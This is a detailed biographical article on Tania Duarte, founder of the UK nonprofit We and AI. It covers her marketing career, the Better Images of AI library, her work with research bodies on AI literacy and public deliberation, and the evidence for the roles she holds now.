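# Tania Duarte, founder of We and AI

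## Who is Tania Duarte, and why did she found We and AI?

In 2020, Tania Duarte founded We and AI, a British nonprofit that promotes critical thinking about artificial intelligence. She had previously worked in marketing and business consultancy for about thirty years. She is not a technologist and has said that she cannot code. She also leads Better Images of AI, a free library of pictures that publishers can use instead of the usual robots and glowing brains.

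We and AI is based in Hammersmith, London, and relies on volunteers. *We and AI*, its entry in Mapping the Arts and Humanities, a directory of UK research organisations, describes its purpose as giving the public more say over whether and how AI is used. The organisation focuses on people who have little part in AI decisions and data, and on those whom automation could hurt most. Its members design and teach courses and workshops, advise organisations on how to talk about AI, and contribute to policy discussions. Recent projects include a review that sorts the harms chatbots can do to individual users into 13 types, and an open letter calling for public investment in "critical AI literacy".

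AI literacy is the knowledge and skills people need to understand and judge AI systems and their effects. For example, when a website chooses which job adverts each visitor sees, someone with AI literacy knows that a statistical model makes the choice, that the model learned from past data, and that the data may have skewed it. Critical AI literacy also involves asking who built the model, who profits from it, which applicants lose out, and whether anyone should distribute job adverts this way at all.

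*To increase public power in AI decision making, we must increase critical AI literacy*, the text of We and AI's 2026 home page, uses "critical AI literacy" fairly loosely to mean critical thinking about AI. It contrasts this with training in how to use AI tools, such as the UK government's free AI Skills Boost courses. *Critical AI*, on the university researcher's personal site olivia.science, defines the term much more demandingly, as everything a person must know to hold an expert-level critical view, including enough computer and cognitive science to tell hype from a sound theoretical claim. That definition suits a university department whose students study AI, but it would demand too much of the people We and AI works with, most of whom have no technical training.

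### Her career in marketing

Duarte's published biographies give similar outlines of her career but no dates. According to the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, she spent 30 years in consultancy, business and marketing management, some of it in tech startups. She was chief marketing officer at TPXimpact, a digital services group, and head of marketing and communications at FutureLearn. She has an MBA and a Diploma in Digital Business Leadership. Inclusion Forum's 2021 biography, *Tania Duarte*, also lists work in retail, leisure and traditional media, and a qualification in Scrum, a method of managing software projects in short cycles.

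FutureLearn offers online courses from universities and companies. The Open University founded it in 2012, according to Times Higher Education's *FutureLearn*.

The order of these jobs is unclear. The Turing Institute and Tech Policy Press, in *Tania Duarte*, both mention TPXimpact and FutureLearn straight after a sentence about her work before We and AI, which suggests that both jobs came earlier. But TPXimpact only took that name in the autumn of 2021. Its parent company, The Panoply, launched the new brand on 23 September, in *Intention to change name to TPXimpact Holdings PLC* (2021), and confirmed the change on 1 October, in TPXimpact's *Change of Name and Website* (2021).

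The name alone proves little. The group's stock market ticker was already TPX, and one of its subsidiaries was called TPX Manifesto by December 2018, when the law firm Lewis Silkin (2018) announced the group's purchase of a digital agency. Anyone who had worked for The Panoply might well put the later name on a CV.

The timing is better evidence, and it suggests that Duarte more likely than not took the TPXimpact job after We and AI had started. She said in 2020 that she had spent the previous four years, so from about 2016, at a business magazine and events company. The Panoply joined the stock market in December 2018, midway through that period. The Inclusion Forum biography of 2021 mentions neither TPXimpact nor FutureLearn, the two employers that later biographies highlight. If she did join TPXimpact later, she held a senior marketing post while running a volunteer organisation, and the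 "before" in her biographies is imprecise.

There is less evidence about Duarte's job at FutureLearn. Shortly before the site opened, Claire Davenport listed the company's six marketing staff, including herself, in *Meet the Marketing and Communications Team*, and Duarte was not among them. This rules out only the earliest period, and the job could still date from before 2016 or after 2021.

### Why she left

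Duarte gave the fullest account of the founding herself, within months of the events, in *Tania Duarte, Co-Founder of We & AI*, a 2020 episode of the podcast We Get Real AF. Neither the episode nor her biographies name the magazine and events company. She said it focused on disruptive technology and, from about 2016, taught "innovation leaders" about AI and how to use it to make their companies more efficient.

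As she learned more, she grew uncomfortable and began to wonder whether she was "on the right side of history" in urging people to rush ahead, sometimes with technology for its own sake. The turning point was a set of case studies in which AI had amplified bias against women. After decades at work, she had hoped that equality for women was improving. Now it seemed to her that the gains could vanish very quickly, and that hardly anyone knew. Elsewhere in the interview, she recalled starting her career in her early twenties in a "macho" and male-dominated workplace, which may help explain why those cases affected her so strongly.

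She resigned, with six months' notice to work, and began to think about a nonprofit where she could use her marketing and communications skills to spread awareness of the problems. We and AI says in an earlier version of its home page, *For artificial intelligence to work for everyone*, that it has been working since the beginning of 2020, so she probably resigned in 2019.

Duarte told the hosts that she was no technophobe, and that people who only hear frightening things about AI stop engaging with it. When asked for a favourite use of technology, she chose a United Nations project in Uganda, which five University of London students had found for We and AI that week. The project used speech recognition on local radio phone-ins to identify the problems callers talked about, so that aid programmes could respond.

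Her own habits hadn't changed much, either. She liked personalised adverts and said she would leave her cookies switched on (cookies are small files that let websites track a visitor). But her view of other people's position had changed. She knew why an advert for a dress kept appearing as she browsed the internet, and she could afford the dress. Someone who didn't know might think the repeated advert meant she was supposed to buy it, and go into debt. Knowing a little about how the targeting works is a basic form of AI literacy, and it makes the adverts easier to resist.

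Duarte chose to teach the public rather than lobby ministers or advise companies, partly because of the shortcomings she saw in the alternatives. She told We Get Real AF that there were already, by her count, some 160 frameworks for AI ethics. Many companies also had their own principles, but they often lacked a process for putting them into practice and were always under commercial pressure to ship quickly. Policymakers often knew too little to write good rules. In the UK, people who suffered discrimination by an algorithm had little recourse, partly because they did not know it had happened. Customers, employees and voters would also have to apply pressure, but they could hardly do so if they had never heard of the problem. Duarte was used to dealing with a lack of public awareness after thirty years in marketing.

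### The examples of bias she gave

When the hosts asked how ordinary people encounter AI bias, Duarte gave several examples from memory. She named no study, company or product for any of them, so they are best read as illustrations of her concerns.

Her first example came from the pandemic, when airport staff were checking travellers' temperatures with handheld thermometers. She said computer vision software labelled a photograph of a white hand holding one as a thermometer or digital device, but labelled it "gun" when the hand was dark-skinned. She explained that such systems learn to associate whatever appears together in their training pictures. Another program had learned to recognise wolves from photographs with snow in them, so it labelled dogs in the snow as wolves.

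The thermometer story is alarming, but she left out a good deal. She described software that labels pictures, and did not say whether any airport used it or how many pictures it got wrong. A listener could easily mistake this for a story about an airport scanner that took a passenger's thermometer for a weapon.

Her second example was recruitment. A platform learns from data on who got which jobs in the past and uses it to select candidates. Women have held fewer highly paid jobs, so the platform does not show them adverts for such jobs, and they do not apply. The next round of data then contains even fewer women in those jobs, and the pattern repeats. This loop is what she meant by AI amplifying bias rather than just copying it. The bias is also very hard to detect, because women who are never shown an advert cannot complain about it.

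The reasoning holds for any system that relies only on past outcomes. But Duarte conflated two separate steps, ranking candidates for an employer and choosing who sees an advert. Different companies often handle these steps, and evidence of bias in one is not evidence of bias in the other.

She was least reliable on numbers. She said facial recognition had a very high rate of false positives for people with darker skin, "up to 98%" or something like it. That could mean the share of alerts that are false or the share of dark-skinned people who are wrongly flagged, which are very different measures. If cameras scan 10,000 passers-by and raise 50 alerts, 49 of them wrong, then 98% of the alerts are false, but the system has wrongly flagged fewer than one passer-by in 200. Her wording suggests the second meaning, which would be a far more extreme claim, but she gave no source that would settle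 it. She had, however, said near the start that she would not call herself an expert.

Her other objection to facial recognition would apply even to a perfectly accurate system. She asked which neighbourhoods the police point the cameras at, and how the technology fits into the wider justice system. Towards the end of the interview, she told listeners who work in business to start with small questions, such as what their company's ethical principles mean for their current project, and build up to a big one, "should we even be building this?" That question is central to critical AI literacy, though she did not use the term in 2020.

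### Founder or co-founder, and the first years

It is unclear whether Duarte founded We and AI alone. The podcast's title describes her as co-founder, but the episode description uses "founder". The Inclusion Forum also listed her as "Co-Founder" in 2021. More recent biographies, including those from the Turing Institute, Tech Policy Press and AIhub, in *Tania Duarte*, use "Founder". Computer Weekly's 2024 list of rising stars among women in UK technology has "founder" in the heading of her entry and "co-founded" in the text.

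None of them names another founder. Duarte describes the decision as her own, saying that she resigned and started thinking about a nonprofit. "Co-founder" may have been a courtesy to the volunteers who joined at the start, and been dropped over time, but this is a guess. "Founder" is the safer word for her role, as long as readers don't take it to mean that she built the organisation alone.

She did not claim to have done so. She told We Get Real AF that the volunteers' effort and expertise overwhelmed her every day, and that the organisation was still at an early stage and keen to hear from anyone who could help shape its programmes. We and AI concentrated on the UK but had advisers in other countries. Mapping the Arts and Humanities still lists it as a volunteer organisation in an entry last updated in September 2026. Because it relies on volunteers, a project that carries its name may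 be largely the work of people other than Duarte.

According to Better Images of AI, the volunteers' early work included the Race and AI Toolkit, along with workshops on AI literacy and on AI in society. In 2021 Duarte was using her Inclusion Forum biography to look for people to test the toolkit. Neither page gives much more than its name, so its contents and the results of any testing are unclear. The subject fits Duarte's 2020 interview, in which she suggested people could learn about AI the way they were then educating themselves about systemic racism. She also praised the women in machine learning who were taking abuse online for speaking out about racial bias.

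In those years, We and AI mainly aimed to bring a wider range of people into making AI. It encouraged people from underrepresented groups to consider careers in AI and data, and pressed technology companies to value varied life experience in their teams and among their leaders. Duarte reasoned that people who have all lived similar lives will struggle to foresee how a product affects anyone else, which lets bias in.

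She also thought that people discussing AI bias got too "hung up" on fairness. She argued that a model that gives wrong answers for one group of people is a worse product, and that companies should treat bias as a business problem. The argument fits her decades of talking to executives, who are probably more willing to listen to it than to a moral appeal. But it works only when the error hurts the company. An employer that fills every vacancy loses little that it can see when its job adverts never reach women. Duarte partly conceded this when she said that companies faced little legal risk and that the public needed to push for legislation to increase it.

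We and AI has since changed its emphasis. Its earlier home page headline was a call for "a greater diversity of people" to be involved in AI, while the 2026 headline is about public power over decisions about AI, including the decision not to use it at all.

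## What has she done in Better Images of AI?

Better Images of AI, Duarte's other main project, opened its library on 14 December 2021 with what it called the first commissioned and curated stock images of AI (Price, 2021, *New Resource*). Stock images are ready-made pictures that publishers license to illustrate a subject. The project's members thought most existing stock images of AI misled people about it.

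### The case against robots and brains

In 2023 Duarte and Kanta Dihal, then a researcher at Cambridge, wrote a guide for people who choose or make pictures of AI. *Better Images of AI* (Dihal and Duarte, 2023) objects to humanoid robots because they hide the people responsible. Designers, data labellers and managers all contribute to a system that sorts job applications, but a picture of an android at a desk suggests that the system acts by itself, so readers may not ask who built it or decided to use it. Jenn Chubb and Raziye Buse Çetin, two members of the project's network, wrote in LSE's *We need better AI imagery for better science communication* (2022) that pictures of robots can also suggest robots are involved when they aren't. Maggie Mustaklem, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, made the same point in the Reuters Institute interview *What's wrong with the robots?*, comparing it to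 putting a photo of a pear above an article about apples.

The mismatch is easy to verify, since a language model has no body, but the claim about responsibility is harder to establish. Dihal and Duarte support it with a paper in which the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that making machines seem human is hazardous, but she does not measure whom readers blame.

They object to images of brains because these overstate what AI can do. People who see a mechanical brain may think that machines can do anything a human brain can, or soon will, whereas they say AI technologies are "highly specialised". That was true of most of the AI in use in early 2023, but it is out of date now that a single general-purpose model can write software, translate and work on research mathematics. A glowing brain is still a poor illustration because it doesn't show how such a model works, but a reader who concludes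 from it that AI can do many kinds of mental work is less mistaken now than in early 2023.

In their guide, Dihal and Duarte argue that science-fiction scenes draw attention to an imagined future and away from systems that already affect people. They cite research in which non-experts equated AI with robotics or referred to androids from films. The confusion is real, but stock images may not be the cause, since Dihal and Duarte also write that twentieth-century science fiction has shaped expectations of AI more than any single existing technology has. Vrabič Dežman (2025), in *Images of AI*, argues that the blue, futuristic style leaves out the labour, natural resources and financial speculation behind AI. He studied what keeps these pictures in circulation and did not try to measure their effect on the public.

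The claim about gender and ethnicity has the most direct support, because the pictures often show white robots and white men in suits. In a 2020 paper, *The Whiteness of AI*, Dihal and Stephen Cave argued that depicting robots as white associates intelligence with being white. The guide makes the stronger claim that such pictures are a barrier to racial diversity in AI development, but it doesn't test this prediction about how people behave.

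The guide reproduces a page of Google Images results for "artificial intelligence" from January 2023, and Vrabič Dežman's article reproduces one from January 2025. The later page is still full of brains, white robots and the colour blue. These pages are good evidence of what a hurried editor will find, but not of what newspapers print.

### Do the pictures change what readers believe?

An American experiment comes closest to an answer. For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,936 adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI, to which the researchers randomly added a sentence about AI's promise, one about its dangers, both or neither. They also randomly assigned participants to see an Amazon smart speaker and the Siri logo, two real personal robots, menacing film AIs such as the Terminator, or no picture. Participants then said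 whether they supported developing AI, publicly funding research on it and banning it. The researchers averaged the answers on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 meant the strongest support for AI.

Pictures alone made no statistically significant difference, but they mattered slightly in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the hopeful sentence and saw the speaker and Siri logo, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who read the warning and saw the film AIs. Those two groups differed in both text and picture, so the pictures alone don't explain the half-point gap.

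This is evidence against the simple fear that a glimpse of a frightening robot turns people against AI. We learn much less from it about the project's main concern, which is whether people understand AI. A reader could keep the same opinion on research funding and still come away thinking that a chatbot is a kind of robot. The definition is also a problem because it described AI as computers "being able to think for themselves", so every participant had already met the idea that robot pictures supposedly spread.

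Neither this experiment nor the research that Dihal and Duarte cite shows that replacing a robot with a better picture changes what readers believe. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), researchers compared people's views before and after they read packets of articles with or without human-like wording. A similar test with pictures would not be hard to design. For now, the strongest argument for the library is accuracy. A robot is the wrong illustration for an article about a language model, so an editor has reason to replace it even without proof of harm.

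### From the brief to the library

Duarte partly blames low pay for the clichés. In 2023 she said that big image libraries often pay creators $5 to $25 per image (Rees, 2023, *Co-creating better images of AI*). At that rate, creators have no time to research AI, so they copy what already exists. Vrabič Dežman adds that search engines and stock platforms keep promoting familiar pictures, which makes new ones hard to find.

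Better Images of AI also accepts donated art, but its commissions start with a brief on a particular aspect of AI. It ran one series with AIxDESIGN, a community of artists, designers and researchers, and AI4Media, a European research consortium. AIxDESIGN told applicants to the open call that each artist would work independently, meet the project team twice to present ideas and hear feedback, and then deliver three final images. Duarte has taught volunteers to check the written descriptions of finished images, label the images and upload them, at an event announced in the University of Cambridge's *Better Images of AI Workshop*.

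The commissioned images carry a Creative Commons licence, CC BY 4.0. Anyone may copy, alter and publish them for free, even commercially, if they give credit and mention any changes. Other images may have different terms, so Better Images of AI tells users of its *Images of AI library* to follow the licence on each image's card.

The commissions went to Jazmin Morris, Clarote, and the duo Anne Fehres and Luke Conroy. The commissions and an open call to the community produced 14 new images, according to AI4Media's *Better Images of Responsible AI*. One by Morris shows a young woman whose cornrows rise into a braided structure with round knots at the joints, like a diagram of a neural network. Fehres and Conroy's images include "Humans Do The Heavy Data Lifting" and "AI Models Built From Fossils".

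"Data Processing", a drawing by the artist Yasmine Boudiaf, shows three groups of simple figures with a page in the middle. Squiggly bands run from the figures towards the page, where they become a neat rectangle of straight lines. Boudiaf told Rees that the drawing represents a language model processing a meeting. Software records the speech, turns it into text, selects the relevant parts and produces a short summary.

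A picture of a robot taking notes would show none of those steps. It would also leave out the people whose words the system uses, or turn them into its audience. In Boudiaf's drawing, everything on the page comes from those people, and the change from squiggles to straight lines suggests that a tidy summary loses some of what they said. Unlike a robot, which everyone recognises at once, the drawing needs a caption, because few readers would otherwise guess that it shows a meeting.

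### Duarte's own part

Computer Weekly calls Duarte the project's lead, the University of Cambridge calls her its co-founder, and Rees writes that she coordinates it. These can all be true, since We and AI, which she runs, manages the project. She had help from the beginning. In their guide, she and Dihal thank Alexa Steinbrück, Buse Çetin, Merve Hickok and Patricia Gestoso for the initial work it built on.

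Duarte was "Better Images Lead" on the commissions with AI4Media, which ran from September 2023 to January 2024. AIxDESIGN's *Better Images of Responsible AI* lists Ploipailin Flynn as project lead and Nadia Piet as creative lead. So Duarte represented the Better Images of AI library on a team they led, and the artists and Piet deserve the credit for how the pictures look.

The project's academic team says in *Better Images of AI*, an entry in the database of the UK research funder UKRI, that Duarte and Boudiaf led a workshop during London Data Week in July 2023. In a more detailed account, Rees, who managed the workshop, says that Duarte opened it and welcomed the participants, Robert Elliot-Smith of Digital Catapult hosted, and Boudiaf was one of two artists who each held a public conversation with a technology specialist. Volunteers from We and AI helped at the tables. "Led" is fair if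 it means that Duarte was responsible for the event, but she did not teach it.

More than 50 people came to the Science Gallery in London for the two-hour session. Boudiaf talked to Tamsin Nooney of the BBC about language models, and the illustrator Emily Rand talked to Sam Nutt of the London Office of Technology and Innovation about AI in local councils. Participants listened to each conversation for about 15 minutes and then drew for about as long. One participant avoided robots but still made AI look human, using an image generator to depict a language model as a toddler covered in paint. Nooney objected that this gave the model too much credit, because a toddler has a basic physical grasp of the world.

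Another participant, Aisha Sobey, drew a computer that lists the letters in "banana" and then claims to have "solved the banana". Rand began with rows of people and cursors that selected the white, able-bodied ones, then combined them with a sketch of a city. Her finished picture, "AI City", went into the library along with Boudiaf's. Duarte said afterwards that the project was an "unfunded non-profit" that relied heavily on volunteers and donated art. It did win money for particular pieces of work, including these commissions, so she presumably meant that it had no funding for everyday running.

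### How large the library is, and who uses it

The library held 26 images when researchers tested it with users in 2022, and it grew to 36 during their project. Another 30 were added in November 2023, one a day, bringing the total to 66. The library's page gives no total, but by December 2024 it also listed at least 19 images from a project called Archival Images of AI, so the library must have held at least 85 unless some had been withdrawn. Later additions have probably taken it past 90.

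Estimates of how often publishers use the images are much less reliable. The academic team reports 261,000 uses in the UKRI entry, based on the number of results from a Google News search for "better images of AI" in March 2024. The team stated that every result displayed at least one image from the library, but nobody could have checked that many pages. Google's totals are rough estimates, and a search for the project's name also finds repeated copies of an article and articles that mention the project without using its pictures. The search also misses publishers who used an image without credit. With 66 images in the library, the figure would mean an average of nearly 4,000 uses of each one. Because it counts search results, it would be misleading to quote it as a count of uses.

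The named users are better evidence. According to the same entry, they include Time, The Independent, The Washington Post, the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The list is impressive for such a small library, but the library's small size limits its usefulness. Mustaklem praised the project but found that none of its images suited one of her healthcare clients.

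Some of the library's influence would not appear in any count. Duarte told Wodecki, in *AI's image problem*, an article for the trade magazine Capacity, that some larger outlets had "really got the memo" and were commissioning their own pictures using some of the library's techniques. She was pleased, and said good images had been "incredibly rare when we first started".

She was more worried about YouTube channels and blogs that use AI image generators. The clichés had become more varied but no better: "you might get an orange robot as well as a white robot". People who could never have made a picture before could now produce ones that "tick every bad box". As an example, she said Google had published little official imagery for Gemini, so creators generated robots to represent it, and even professionals mistook these for Google's own.

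AI Snake Oil's *Generative AI models generate AI hype* also warned journalists and artists that image generators repeat the clichés of stock photos. When Vrabič Dežman asked ChatGPT for an image of artificial intelligence in January 2025, he got a humanoid figure with a glowing, transparent brain. This was one request to a model that has since been superseded, so it doesn't show how common the problem is now.

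### Old archives and the problem of diversity

AIxDESIGN ran Archival Images of AI with the Netherlands Institute for Sound & Vision and We and AI. The project showed people how to make new pictures from old ones in museum and library collections. Its playbook came out at the end of 2024, and AIhub's *Playbook released with guidance on creating images of AI* (2025) introduced it to researchers.

One of its artists, Hanna Barakat, then used archives for the harder task of making seven images to represent diversity in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's teaching about AI in Cambridge. The images were for courses, websites and event programmes. Sobey, who had drawn the banana in 2023, was behind the project, and the Cambridge Diversity Fund paid for it.

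In *Hanna Barakat’s image collection & the paradoxes of depicting diversity in AI*, Barakat (2025) shows why she rejected the obvious solution of a classroom with a careful mix of skin colours and perhaps a wheelchair. In her example of such a picture, the students are diverse, but the teacher is still an older white man and a blue holographic robot floats in the middle. She regarded this as tokenism, which uses people from marginalised groups to make an institution look inclusive.

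Barakat made collages from archive photographs, using anonymous hands, threads and shadows to represent people whose work went unacknowledged. In one, a man changes a cable on the Bombe, the machine that helped to break German codes at Bletchley Park, and the shadow of a woman falls across him. This works well for women, because they did much of the codebreaking there. Ethnic diversity is harder to show because, as Barakat notes, it was not necessarily common in the British settings she was depicting. Adding Black or Asian students to a photograph of an old Cambridge laboratory may invent a history that flatters the university, but leaving the photograph alone repeats their absence. She also had few openly licensed pictures to choose from, and imperial interests had shaped the archives that held them.

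An earlier collage of hers, "Weaving Wires 2", shows how easily a picture can include a mistake. It depicts Navajo women weaving at a row of computers, and the library's description mentions a cluster of teepees in the distance. Teepees were the homes of the Plains peoples, while the Navajo traditionally lived in hogans, houses of timber and earth.

Sobey said of the Cambridge commission that the artists, including those who entered an accompanying public competition, had often struggled to bring diverse people and Cambridge together, and "we didn't solve that challenge in these images". She thought part of the answer was for places like Cambridge to have more diverse people in them.

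## What has she done with UK research bodies?

Duarte had already worked with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the Cambridge centre whose teaching Barakat illustrated. In 2022 the centre began a study of what people who publish pictures of AI need from those pictures. Dihal led the study, and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), a public funder, paid for it.

### The Cambridge study and its guide

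The team built a network of more than a hundred people who make, commission or use pictures of AI, including journalists, marketers, academics and artists. It invited up to 20 of them at a time to four online roundtables, according to the project's UKRI entry. There they discussed why they chose particular images and what reaction they wanted from their audience. In four workshops, participants went through the 26 images then in the library and considered which they could use and for what, and what was missing.

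Chubb and Çetin wrote while the workshops were under way that anyone with a professional interest in communicating AI could apply to join. This probably attracted people who already disliked the usual pictures. Their complaints are good evidence of what communications staff and editors want, but weaker evidence that the pictures mislead the public, because hardly anyone took part as an ordinary reader.

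Staff at BBC Research and Development, the broadcaster's technology research department, spent working hours on the project. They helped to organise the roundtables and workshops and continued to develop the library's website, and one of them co-chaired several sessions. The BBC also knew many journalists, and the academic team believes that at least five of the people quoted in the final guide would not have come without its involvement. Through partnerships with artists, the BBC contributed more than a dozen images to the library.

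Tristan Ferne of BBC R&D also ran an event at the Manchester Science Festival in 2022. Hundreds of children took part, and the team collected over a hundred drawings of what AI looked like to them. The researchers wanted to learn where children get their ideas about AI. Few other parts of the project involved people who did not work with AI or write about it.

The main result was a guide that Dihal and Duarte wrote together and launched at the Alan Turing Institute on 24 January 2023, with 50 invited guests present.

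They recommend four tests for a picture. Honesty means showing only what a system can do, so an article about medical AI should not have an android with a stethoscope. Humanity means showing the people who build and use AI, including the workers who label its data. Necessity means asking whether the article needs a picture of AI, because a picture of a farm may be better for a story about AI in agriculture. Specificity means showing the particular technology or effect the article discusses.

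The guide's advice on necessity is the easiest to follow, because any editor can find a photograph of a farm. Its advice on honesty and humanity can conflict. Software that picks adverts does so without anyone checking each choice. An honest picture of it might have to show that nobody is watching, because a picture of an attentive person at a screen would falsely reassure readers. Such software is an exception to the claim, which the guide quotes from a journalism professor in support of humanity, that "the human is always in the loop".

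The guide also lists things to avoid besides robots and brains. Dihal and Duarte think that blue can look male, clinical and distant, and that it encourages people to resign themselves to AI. Columns of falling code come from the *Matrix* films, in which machines enslave humans, and anyone who misses the reference sees only a wall of symbols. Pictures of a human and a robot hand almost touching, after Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam*, make AI and its developers seem godlike.

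Participants asked for more images with people in them, images for children, and images of specific technologies such as biometrics, which identifies people by their faces or other physical features. A researcher from Nigeria had tried to imagine an illustration for a report on African women in AI but "basically drew a blank", thinking only of brains, neurons and the colour blue.

About six weeks after the launch, the academic team gave examples of the guide's influence. The Pulitzer Center on Crisis Reporting in Washington replaced a human-like image of AI, and the news producer Joe Amditis redesigned his e-book about ChatGPT. Both changes were real but small. The team was less careful about the House of Lords. Someone who had been at the launch showed the guide to a communications colleague who had already finished an animation for an inquiry into autonomous weapons. The colleague said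 the guide would have been very helpful. The team took this as a strong sign that she would do things differently next time, before anyone had seen whether she did.

### Teaching for *Making good*

In late 2024, We and AI taught 47 members of the public enough about AI for them to say what they wanted from it. The teaching was part of a public deliberation, in which people learn about an issue, discuss it and then give considered views. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which the Nuffield Foundation established in 2018, ran the deliberation in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton. *Making good* (O’Keeffe, 2025) describes the teaching as a partnership with We and AI, and thanks Duarte and Lizzie Remfry in particular. We and AI describes it as a commission from the institute.

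O'Keeffe led the report. The AHRC funded this work too, through a programme called BRAID. The deliberation was part of a larger project, Public Voices in AI, funded by Responsible AI UK and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council.

Two community researchers in each place recruited participants and helped plan the workshops. They looked for people AI research usually leaves out. A third of the participants had experienced poverty, and 26% said they had a disability. The institute did not try to make the groups representative, so percentages of participants are weak evidence about the wider population.

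Each group first met in late November to discuss what "public good" meant to them, before turning to AI. All three then joined the same online sessions on 3, 9 and 12 December. They met again in their own towns between 14 and 16 December, while the teaching was fresh in their minds, to say what they expected from AI.

The first session covered AI in daily life, its history, and the labour, equipment and data behind it. In the second, participants saw how to build a simple predictive model by sorting pictures of faces by emotion. This is a good way to explain bias, because two people may disagree about whether a face looks angry or worried, and the model learns whichever label they settle on. Participants also tried out prompts on generative AI to look for bias and see whose values the output reflected. The third session covered emotion recognition software and regulation in the EU, UK and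 US. It also included a role-playing game in which small groups made decisions about using AI and dealt with the unintended consequences.

We and AI worked with the institute to build the sessions around four ideas: AI isn't artificial, because it depends on human workers and physical resources; it isn't like a human; it isn't always right; and it isn't neutral.

Many participants were enthusiastic about using AI in climate science and cancer diagnosis, and some with ADHD or dyslexia said it had put them on a level with other people at work. But participants thought efficiency was worthwhile only if it gave people something they valued. When a Southampton group considered a care home, it was happy for AI to help with medicine records and ordering supplies so that staff could spend more time with residents, but it did not want AI to replace the staff's company.

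The Brixton group decided unanimously that AI should not diagnose mental health problems, and it also opposed using AI to make art. Environmental damage was a red line for every group, and participants wanted much better evidence about it than the sessions had given them. The institute's researchers drew four expectations from the groups' statements: AI should be fair and centred on people, it should serve human relationships, its developers should consider future generations, and organisations should use it only where it is necessary and effective.

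### Could the teaching have steered them?

It could have, because the sessions had a clear slant. The four main ideas correct only overestimates of AI. O'Keeffe also writes that the team wanted to help participants reclaim the story of AI from corporate interests. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *We must act on AI literacy to protect public power*, which sets out the position Duarte had already taken, warns that without better AI literacy, public opinion will probably stay tied to narrow and often harmful accounts of AI. A teacher who believes this may take more critical opinions as proof that people have understood.

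One of the four ideas was also partly out of date, like the guide's claim that AI is highly specialised. Participants learned that AI isn't like a human because developers build it for specific tasks and it can't apply knowledge to new situations as people can, although general-purpose chatbots were already widely used. Anyone who believed this had a reason to keep AI out of some jobs permanently, even if the limitation proved temporary. A young asylum seeker in Belfast was frightened that the Home Office might use AI to decide applications, since "we know AI lacks the emotion and critical thinking of a human". He may have thought so for years, but it is close to what he had just been taught.

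Belfast's discussion of facial recognition is harder to interpret. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, 91% of people across the UK and 88% in Northern Ireland saw the technology as broadly beneficial. The Belfast participants who played decision-makers felt unable to introduce it for the police at that time, mainly because they did not trust how the police were overseen. O'Keeffe attributes the contrast to local history and the chance to discuss a specific case. Both explanations are plausible, but the participants had also just spent three sessions on the faults of AI, unlike the people surveyed.

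Still, the teaching can't explain everything. All three groups attended the same sessions, but some of Southampton's musicians and artists already used AI in their work and were far more open to it than Brixton's group. Participants brought up art themselves; nobody had planned to discuss it in the workshops or the online sessions.

Much of the distrust came from experience. Brixton has long waits for mental health care, and a Belfast man who had worked in trade unions for years predicted that in practice AI would mean "brown envelopes", or bribes. Some people became more hopeful, including one who had arrived cynical and probably quite fearful but saw a lot of potential in AI after talking to the others.

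So the shared sessions may explain some of what the groups had in common, though not why they differed. To find out how much, the institute could have asked the same questions before and after the teaching, and given another group a different course. O'Keeffe reports no such comparison. She says the teaching increased uncertainty "to some degree", as people discovered technologies they hadn't known existed. One participant admitted to not knowing what AI was before the sessions, and the choice of teacher matters a great deal for someone starting with so little knowledge.

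### The Turing board and a course for Scotland

The Alan Turing Institute hosted one of the Cambridge workshops and the guide's launch, and Duarte has sat on its Public Engagement and Ecosystem Strategy Advisory Board. She has probably left the board. AIhub's biography of her lists the seat as current, while Tech Policy Press lists it as past. The AIhub text appears to be older, because it omits a collection of articles on AI hype that she edited, which Tech Policy Press includes.

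Neither biography gives dates for her board seat. AIhub mentions an award from 2021, so she was probably on the board in that year or later. The Alan Turing Institute's own speaker biography of her doesn't mention the board, which would be odd if she were still a member, so "former member" is the safer description. None of the three biographies describes what she did on the board.

The Turing Institute also supported "Living with AI", a free five-week online course that We and AI helped to create for the Scottish AI Alliance. The Alliance is a partnership between the Scottish Government and The Data Lab, an innovation centre, according to the Scottish Digital Academy's *Think Data and AI*. The Data Lab paid for the course. The credits of the Scottish AI Alliance's *Children and young people* list We and AI as a "branding partner", along with the Turing Institute and the Royal Society of Edinburgh.

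That description understates the role of We and AI, which designed content, as it explained in AIhub's *We and AI free online course “Living with AI” is back* (2024). It aimed the course at the average reading age of the public and assumed no particular level of education. It isn't clear how much of the material was Duarte's own.

The Scottish AI Alliance opened the course in September 2023 because it had found few credible free resources that explained AI in non-technical terms, according to its *Living with AI*. The course covers AI's effects on work and society, the problems AI causes and what may come next. A second run began in January 2024, and the Alliance relaunched the course on 1 March 2025.

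By the Scottish AI Alliance's own count after the relaunch, more than 1,500 people have taken the course and 34% of learners complete it. If that rate applies to everyone who started, about 510 people have finished, which is a small number for a course meant for the general public in a country of about 5.5 million. The Alliance has had more success with organisations. Its partners on the course have grown from 2 to 17 since the relaunch and include colleges and the Scottish Library and Information Council, which could bring in people who would never look for an AI course themselves.

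## What roles does she hold now, and what does she argue?

Besides running We and AI, Duarte helps lead two networks and sits on the editorial board of an academic journal. The evidence for these posts is a few short biographies that she probably wrote or approved. The two most recent, from the Alan Turing Institute and Tech Policy Press, are undated, but the Turing Institute's mentions a 2024 award, so it dates from that year or later. In the table, "current" means that both biographies list the post in the present tense.

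| Role | Status | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Founding editorial board of *AI and Ethics*, a Springer journal | Current | Inclusion Forum in 2021 and both recent biographies |
| A lead of Tech for Disability, a group within the Tech London Advocates network | Current | Inclusion Forum in 2021 and both recent biographies |
| A lead of the Royal Society of Arts Responsible AI Network | Current | Both recent biographies |
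| Member of the IEEE P7015 working group on data and AI literacy, skills and readiness | Unconfirmed | Both recent biographies, in the present tense |
| Adviser to ETIQ.ai, a startup that made software to reduce algorithmic bias | Probably past | Inclusion Forum in 2021 only |
| Advisory board on public engagement at the Alan Turing Institute | Probably past | Tech Policy Press, in the past tense |

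The IEEE is an engineers' association that writes technical standards. Its working groups usually disband once they finish a standard, so an undated biography is weak evidence that she still belongs to one.

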